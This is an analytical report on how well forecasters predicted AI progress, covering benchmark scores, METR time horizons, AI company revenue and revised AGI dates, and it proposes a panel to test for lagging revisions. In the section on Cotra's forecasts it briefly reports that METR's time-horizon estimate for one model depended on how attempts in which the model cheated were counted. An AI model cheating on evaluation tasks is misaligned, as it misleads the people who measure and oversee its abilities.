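In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% by the following June. A new model, Minerva, then raised the record to 50.3%. Scores had barely changed before Minerva, so no rule for updating a growth rate, fast or slow, would have predicted the jump. The forecasts were also too low for MMLU, but slightly too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

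Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts that he and others had made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his own distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did a little better still. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU. Their MMLU miss is harder to excuse because Steinhardt had publicly pointed out in advance that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%, yet Hypermind's median for a year later was 72.5%.

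The XPT's superforecasters were also slow to expect progress. At first they gave only a 5% chance that models would exceed 55% on MATH in 2024. They raised their forecasts after Minerva, but in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd still gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' revised 95th-percentile forecast, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed theirs for that benchmark.

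The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, the individual forecasters were no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that people also erred in both directions within AI, underestimating benchmark scores but overestimating growth in computing power and in the number of publications.

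### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its respondents followed AI closely, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI helped analyse the results and judged that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks.

The FrontierMath forecast came closest to the outcome. Its combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because an underestimate and an overreaction offset each other. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) counts 138 ranked forecasters from before the announcement and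 275 from after it. The second group overreacted partly because 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI's tests, which determined the outcome, put o3 at no more than 18.7%.

On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, and others called the benchmark hard without extending its trend. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges that the survey also gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to 45%, the forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been 10 points instead of 20.

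Respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings were mixed in accuracy. They gave a median probability of 60% to a rise to medium risk in cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened. They gave only 30% to a rise to high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

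The forecasters were fairly realistic about their own uncertainty. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

### Why revenue forecasts were half the outcome

The survey also gave forecasters an outdated starting point for the revenue question. It put combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) at $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure gives almost $22 billion, which removes about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025.

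Respondents could have predicted much of that growth by extrapolating from the figures in the survey. The survey reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Growth at the same rate would bring it to $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 15 months, to a projected $1 billion, and another year at that rate would bring it to $6.3 billion. Actual revenue was 1.2 times the combined $24.5 billion, and 1.9 times the median forecast.

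Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- or threefold a year, which assumed a slowdown that had not yet begun. Assuming some slowdown was sensible, since young companies' growth usually slows as they get larger. But respondents assumed a sharper slowdown for revenue than for benchmarks, where some of their forecasts were too high and others too low.

### The expert panel

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's members forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

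The experts' median implies a doubling about every 7.1 months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings and 8.4 months remained in the year. The superforecasters' median implies a doubling every 6.9 months. Both are almost exactly METR's long-run trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months. At the pace METR had measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, the record would have reached 5.8 hours by December. The experts expected a much slower pace after that, with a median date of 2030 for an 8-hour time horizon.

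Recent progress gave them reason to expect more. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The rise from that to 1.5 hours in April 2026 is a doubling about every four and a half months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI can't explain much of the later surprise, because the record time horizon was already longer than 30 minutes when the survey began.

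Part of the error was bad luck, because most respondents could not have known METR's figure for Mythos, and that one model accounted for a whole doubling. But the medians were almost certainly too low, since even at the old pace 3.1 hours in May would grow to about 6.7 hours in December.

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro need more caution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best result from many models. The forecast was too low, but a five-year error in the date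 probably overstates how wrong the experts were about ability. (Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025.)

### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon, described in the first section, is a good example of partial adjustment because she explained how she arrived at it. The faster trend since 2024 implied about 50 hours. Measured in doublings, her forecast was about a fifth of the way from the long-run trend to the faster one if the long-run trend implied 20 hours, and about a third of the way if it implied 16. A forecaster with a gain of 0.2 to 0.35 would have made the same forecast.

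A Bayesian who gave the faster trend a 20–35% chance of lasting and averaged the two forecasts would have done the same. That probability was defensible in January 2026, since Epoch AI's evidence for a break in its capability index would have raised an initial probability of 5% to 23%. Others who saw the faster pace also expected it to fade. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another forecaster who expected 2026 to be slower than 2025 but later reversed that view.

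Cotra applied a low gain to only some of her forecasts. In the same set, posted on Planned Obsolescence, she predicted an ECI of 169 at the end of 2026. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year since 2024, so she fully adopted the faster trend for this forecast.

The next surprise came in February, when Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. She then wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Her January median implied a record of about 6.4 hours when that model came out, so the estimate was 0.9 doublings above her forecast, and she raised her year-end forecast by at least 2.1 doublings. A forecaster who starts from the latest figure and corrects her growth estimate with a gain of only 0.28 would make the same revision, because the change in growth compounds over the ten remaining months.

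The larger risk was starting from the latest figure, which was so uncertain that part of the surprise could have been noise. But Cotra had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written software, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks to write.

By November, METR had added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome so far is 1.7 times her January median and at the edge of her original range, which gave a 20% chance to more than about 40 hours. Her March forecast would be too high by a factor of at least 2.5.

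These comparisons are rough because the measure had become very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. Cotra started from METR's own number, so an error that scales all the figures equally would not affect her miss, though a change in the tasks between forecast and outcome could.

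Cotra's forecasts of specific achievements look better calibrated. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores these forecasts as of August. AI had managed about three of the five easier tasks, including the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably managed one of the harder ones, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but was nowhere near organising a wedding. These results were close to the four easier successes and one harder success that her probabilities implied by December. Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. She noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours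 AI.

### Todd's halfway forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would stay on the faster trend seen since 2024 or return to the earlier one, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale.

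On the ECI, the old trend predicts growth of 8.3 points a year and the new one 15.5, so a forecast halfway between them would predict 11.9. This resembles adaptive updating with a gain of 0.5, but a rational forecaster who gave each trend an even chance would make the same forecast. By Epoch AI's later calculation, someone who began with a 15% probability of a break should have reached 50% after seeing data up to December 2025. Todd had less data, so he must have started with a higher probability or given weight to something else, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

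Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 6 hours, about what the 131-day doubling time implies. With a fixed gain of 0.5, he would have moved three quarters of the way to the new trend at the next correction and seven eighths at the one after. His full switch to the new trend fits better with weighing two hypotheses until the evidence favours one. But Todd wrote this account in October 2026, when he knew which trend had held, and one forecaster's memory is weak evidence.

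He may since have overshot on revenue. He thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 could prove too high. His worst miss was in mathematics, where he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In October 2026 he called that estimate "woefully off", because AI seemed to have solved such a problem the month before.

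### Misread percentages or missed acceleration

Todd's point about percentages concerns a separate error, which can make forecasts too low even when progress doesn't speed up. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve steadily. The usual way to straighten the curve is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%.

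Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and the log-odds keep rising at the same rate:

| Years after the start | Straight line in percentage points | Steady progress in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |

By the sixth year the straight-line forecast is 46 points too low. The forecasts are too low every year, and by a growing amount, even though the pace of improvement is constant. This is a form of the exponential growth bias described earlier. It causes the largest errors when scores are low and almost none near 50%, where the curve is nearly straight. Near 100% it makes forecasts too high.

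FrontierMath scores allow a rough separation of forecast errors caused by the choice of scale from those caused by faster progress. The record rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Another year at the same pace would have brought it to 57% if measured in percentage points or 60% in log-odds, so the choice of scale hardly matters in this range. The actual record was 94% by September 2026. At least 30 points of the gap therefore reflect faster progress on this benchmark, on either scale. If Epoch AI's lower figure for o3 is used as the starting point, the two forecasts rise to 63% and 67%, which is still far too low. Progress on FrontierMath may have sped up more than AI progress in general, so this jump doesn't measure the wider trend.

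Misreading percentages is a better explanation for errors in forecasts made from very low scores, such as those for FrontierMath before o3. It can't explain the errors about time horizons and revenue, because these have no ceiling and people usually forecast them by multiplying.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The scenario *AI 2027* is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was also below the prediction, while its revenue was slightly ahead.

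Averaging over categories gave a score of 58–66%, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had scored poorly. Todd adds that the scenario described its authors' most likely path, and that their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, compared with 2028 in the model behind the scenario. Scoring *AI 2027* as a median forecast therefore overstates how over-optimistic its authors were.

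The scenario's best-known graph also contained an error. Its curve showed the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. After GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* called this strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve, and the record was still only 1.5 hours the following April. Progress ran at 66% of the pace that curve predicted, but at 104% of the pace of the trajectory the authors say they intended.

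Several company leaders expected AI advances too soon. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three predictions for 2025 that had failed by January 2026. Elon Musk expected AI to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all code. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions, but the ledger deliberately tracks the loudest claims, which are more likely than most to be extreme. Todd thinks the leaders' errors were small because things they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Leaders have good reason to expect more than outsiders do because they see unreleased models, but they also gain from raising expectations.

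Forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers were fairly accurate. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Their forecasts would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner or later.

### Whether later forecasts were better

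Forecast errors did not shrink steadily from one round to the next. The large misses of 2022 were followed by good forecasts from some people in 2023, and forecasts in the survey for 2025 were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. LEAP's forecasts for 2026 were then too low again. Different people forecast different things each time, so this sequence doesn't show how any one group learned. Still, a single long lag would have produced errors in one direction that gradually shrank. The record looks more like that of people who had adjusted to one pace of progress and were surprised when it changed.

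Cotra's errors changed direction too. In December 2024 she overestimated almost every benchmark in AI Digest's survey, where she finished third. The exception was FrontierMath, because she answered a week before o3 was announced. A year later she underestimated the time horizon. A forecaster with a fixed low gain would not normally switch from overestimating to underestimating while progress is speeding up.

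The revenue forecasts come closest to showing a repeated error. Cotra forecast $17 billion for the end of 2025, and the outcome was about $30 billion. She thought revenue would again grow about fivefold by December 2026, to around $150 billion, but her recorded median was $110 billion, a 3.6-fold rise. According to Todd, superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, roughly three times the previous year's total. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

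## How forecast dates for AGI have been revised

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, so the evidence about how forecasters update comes from their revisions. Most forecasters publish a median date, the year by which they give AGI an even chance of arriving. These dates are hard to interpret because they can keep moving later even when the forecaster has learned nothing surprising.

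### Why a moving median proves little

If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after ln 0.5/ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years. A forecaster who knows this puts her median arrival date 6.6 years ahead. Each year that passes without AGI moves that date a year later, because her median is still 6.6 years ahead. After ten such years, she has postponed her date ten times without making a mistake.

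By contrast, her probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next revision equals its current value. At the start of 2026 she gives a 65% probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2035. A year later she lowers this to 61% if AGI has not arrived, or raises it to 100% if it has. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the weighted average is still 65%. She can be 90% sure that her next revision will be downward, as long as the unlikely upward revision is large enough to balance it.

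How fast a forecaster's median date drifts depends on how uncertain she is. If she is almost certain that AGI will arrive in 2032, an uneventful 2026 hardly changes her median.

### Movement and uncertainty

An earlier section described a test that compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive it from the martingale property. If a probability changes from p to p′, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

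(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The forecaster knows the first factor on the right before the news arrives, and a rational forecaster expects the second to average zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so total movement should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and finally 1.0. Her movement is 5 × 0.1², or 0.05, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. She seems to have updated far too slowly, but a perfect Bayesian could follow the same path if she were forecasting a project that must pass five trials in a row, where each success raises its chances by ten points and any failure ends it. Starting at 50%, she would follow this path in half of all cases. In the other half, her probability would drop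 to zero at some point, and her movement would average 0.45. The average over both halves is 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty, as it should for a Bayesian.

Only an average over many separate questions can therefore show under-reaction. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that with 20 questions starting at 50%, their bounds cannot rule out Bayesian updating, however small the total movement. With 200, a Bayesian's total movement should lie between 14.6 and 85.4 in 95% of cases. Two hundred smooth paths like the one above would add up to only 10, which would be strong evidence of slow updating. But the questions have to be independent, and AGI forecasts are not, because everyone making them is watching the same history.

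Excessive movement is easier to detect. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.69 in movement, roughly the amount produced by swinging between 30% and 70% about 17 times. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that, on average, they changed their forecasts too much, with movement 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty.

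The formula also shows why a single revision is little evidence of whether a forecaster is updating rationally. Redwood Research published one forecaster's revision of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The movement was about 0.02 and uncertainty rose by about 0.08, which looks like over-reaction. Any upward revision from 15% would look the same, because the test counts every step towards 50% as excess movement.

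Dates are even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values is likely under some process. To judge a series of expected dates, researchers would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach human level. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined human level as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table compares the surveys' dates with revised forecasts from Metaculus and two members of the AI Futures Project. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year and forecasters learned nothing new, the forecast date would stay the same number of years away.

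| Forecasters | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | Every task | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 (in 2022) | 45, then 38 |
| AI researchers | Every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | 38, then 24 |
| AI researchers | Every occupation | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) | 142, then 93 |
| Metaculus | AGI | March 2030 (in February 2025) | November 2032 (in April 2025) | 5.1, then 7.6 |
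| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (in January 2026) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) | About 4, then 2 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (in January 2026) | Mid-2030 (in April 2026) | About 6, then 4 |

According to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, researchers' forecast date for human-level AI changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If they had assumed a constant yearly chance of its arrival, the six years that passed without it would have moved the date to 2067. Either the researchers had become more optimistic or they were never as uncertain as a constant chance implies.

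The next revision came only a year later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Both figures fit a constant yearly chance of a little under 3%, up from 1.8% in 2022. At those rates, the probability of human-level AI by 2047 rose from about 37% to 50%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so researchers seem to have responded quickly to publicly visible advances.

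Some of the change may come from who answered. The 2022 survey sampled from two conferences, while the 2023 survey sampled from six venues and had almost four times as many respondents. Another team's 2019 survey included some people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the repeat respondents' combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Newly contacted researchers in the same survey gave answers similar to those from 2016.

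That team also changed the definition to "every or almost every task", and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of its data is not directly comparable. But the new definition is slightly easier to meet, so it should have produced earlier dates, not later ones.

The wording of a survey question can affect forecast dates more than years of news. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable at about the same time. Yet the 2023 respondents put these two milestones 69 years apart, more than five times the size of that year's revision. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half the participants named years for given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each answer and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in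 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### A mathematical milestone

One event forecast in the 2024 survey already seems to have happened. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. These are seven problems, chosen in 2000, that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years before the median date and less than two years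 after the survey.

If the yearly chance is constant, the researchers' median implies about a 4% chance of a solution by then. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, answered a similar question in 2025. Its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). These numbers imply a median date around 2037, though helping is easier than solving.

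Events with a probability of 4% to 10% sometimes happen, and the survey asks about many milestones. The 2016 version had 32, and those forecasts held up well as a group. People are more likely to hear about the worst miss than about milestones that arrived on time. The maths forecast suggests that researchers misjudged mathematics, but a single answer can't show how quickly they updated.

AI models make a similar error about science in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. They used advances from between January 2024 and March 2026 and scored each model on those that appeared after its training data ended. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by amounts ranging from 4.9 months for Llama 3.3 to 35.9 months for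 GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a discovery about opioid receptors that was published in December 2025.

The comparison includes only advances that happened, so even a perfect forecaster would look late. Suppose an advance has a 2% chance of arriving each month. The median wait is then 34 months. Among the advances that arrive within seven months, the average wait is only about four months, so a forecaster who gave the correct median would seem to be 30 months too late. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, seven months before the last of the advances. Its average error was 9.5 months, and selection alone could explain an error that large.

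### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) reports that Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved from March 2030 to November 2032 in about two months in the spring of 2025. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car. The passage of time explains at most two months of the 32-month delay. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the new date implies that the probability of AGI by March 2030 fell from 50% to about 36%. On the prediction market Manifold, the chance that AI would break the trend in US output, productivity or unemployment fell from 52% to 25% between January and April.

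Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved their dates later during 2025. When *AI 2027* came out that April, Lifland's median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. By the start of 2026, he did not expect a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, until early 2032. An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

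In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had reversed direction and moved about a year and a half earlier. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at those doubling times, so a third to a half of his revision may have come from the lower requirement rather than from faster progress. This estimate is rough because their model allows the doubling time to keep shrinking.

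In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat higher confidence. Kokotajlo saw an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, meaning AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them than the best human team. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all expected this milestone in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%.

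Whether they then moved too far depends on how much they should trust METR's figures. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, which gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation with the low end of METR's range, 1.3, gives only about 1.2.

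Lifland and colleagues produced one of the new forecasts by keeping only the runs of the old model that matched the acceleration. This gave a date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The few runs that fit may not be a good guide to the future if the model was wrong about the present. Lifland and colleagues also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They could not determine why the old model had been wrong.

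LEAP provides a cleaner comparison, because the same people answered the same question about the same year. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its members forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, along with those of the public:

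| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three quarters of participants changed their forecast by no more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The superforecasters' new average almost exactly matches the experts' average from nine months earlier. The superforecasters may have been slow to take in what the experts knew, or both groups may have learned from the same new models. One revision is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a third round would show whether the superforecasters keep raising their forecasts.

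In the 2026 survey, LEAP's members also forecast AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Without that condition, the median is nearer 2057. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is harder than LEAP's, so the different definitions can't explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are decades earlier.

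Forecasters' scores on short-range questions do not show which AGI dates are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected this later.

### Whether the reversal rules out lag

Slow updating alone does not explain how forecasters revised their AGI dates in 2025. AI capability had been improving faster since the spring of 2024, so a forecaster who corrected only a small part of the error in her growth estimate each time would have kept moving her date earlier as she caught up. In 2025, most forecasters who publish their dates instead moved them later. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, the median date moves later by one year for each year that passes without it, but this drift is too small to explain the revisions.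 Lifland's date moved about two years later in roughly nine months, and the drift would account for only nine months of that.

Over-reaction to recent news fits better, since it produces revisions that later reverse. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* found that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. One disappointing model release is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, while a year of rapid progress is much stronger. People who react this way might have postponed their dates too far in 2025 and then brought them forward too slowly in 2026. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, which is the pattern that updating too slowly would produce.

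But the evidence for over-reaction is weak. A rational forecaster's revisions also change direction about half the time, and forecasters who read the same news will often reverse together, so their shared reversal is little more than one observation. If both directions were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The AI Futures Project also built a new model around the end of 2025, so some of its later dates may reflect the new method rather than a reaction to news.

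### Updates that forecasters can see coming

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale property to people's worries about AI. He noticed that people who accept an argument about advanced AI in the abstract often become much more worried when they see a capable system, even if they expected one. If they can foresee that reaction and think it will be justified, they should be more worried already. Carlsmith was writing about the danger from AI, but the same reasoning applies to its timing. Someone who has watched forecasters bring their AGI dates forward all year, and expects them to do so again after the next release, should bring her own date forward now.

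The argument applies to the average size of future revisions, not to their likely direction. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance each year knows that her probability for a fixed date will probably fall next year, but she is right not to lower it now. A person may also foresee an unjustified reaction, such as panic after an impressive demonstration.

The martingale property also limits how confident a forecaster can expect to become. If she now gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, she can have at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If she thinks it more likely than not that she will be at 80% within two years, her present probability should be above 40%.

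## How to test AI forecasts for lagging revision

Someone forecasting AI progress lags if she revises her forecasts by less than the evidence available at the time justifies. To test for this, researchers need a regular record of the pace of progress she expected and an estimate of the pace a good model would have predicted from the same data. Published forecasts rarely provide both, but a panel designed to do so could within a few years.

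### Setting up the panel

The organisers fix a short list of targets, such as the longest time horizon that METR has published by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. They state which version of the benchmark counts, who runs it, and what happens if it is discontinued. They also save every score as first published, because forecasters can't react to later corrections. Eva and Winkler likewise used the first official GDP figures.

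Forecast targets should be events rather than the panel's own opinions. For one early LEAP question, panelists forecast what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its write-up after a reader criticised this framing, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it even if it doesn't. Her mean forecast of the share would then be 24% and her median forecast 10%, neither of which matches her 20% probability of rapid progress.

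Each target then goes on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, which means logarithms for time horizons, computing power and revenue, and log-odds for percentages. Some percentages need correcting first. If guessing earns 25% and faulty questions limit the best possible score to 95%, a score of 60% is halfway between the two, so its corrected log-odds should be zero. Epoch AI made this kind of correction for WeirdML V2.

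The same people answer every quarter. They estimate the present value and give medians for several future dates. With forecasts measured in doublings, two forecasts from the same day give a person's implied growth rate:

implied growth = (forecast for the later date − forecast for the earlier date) / time between the dates

If she raises both forecasts equally after a high score, this rate doesn't change.

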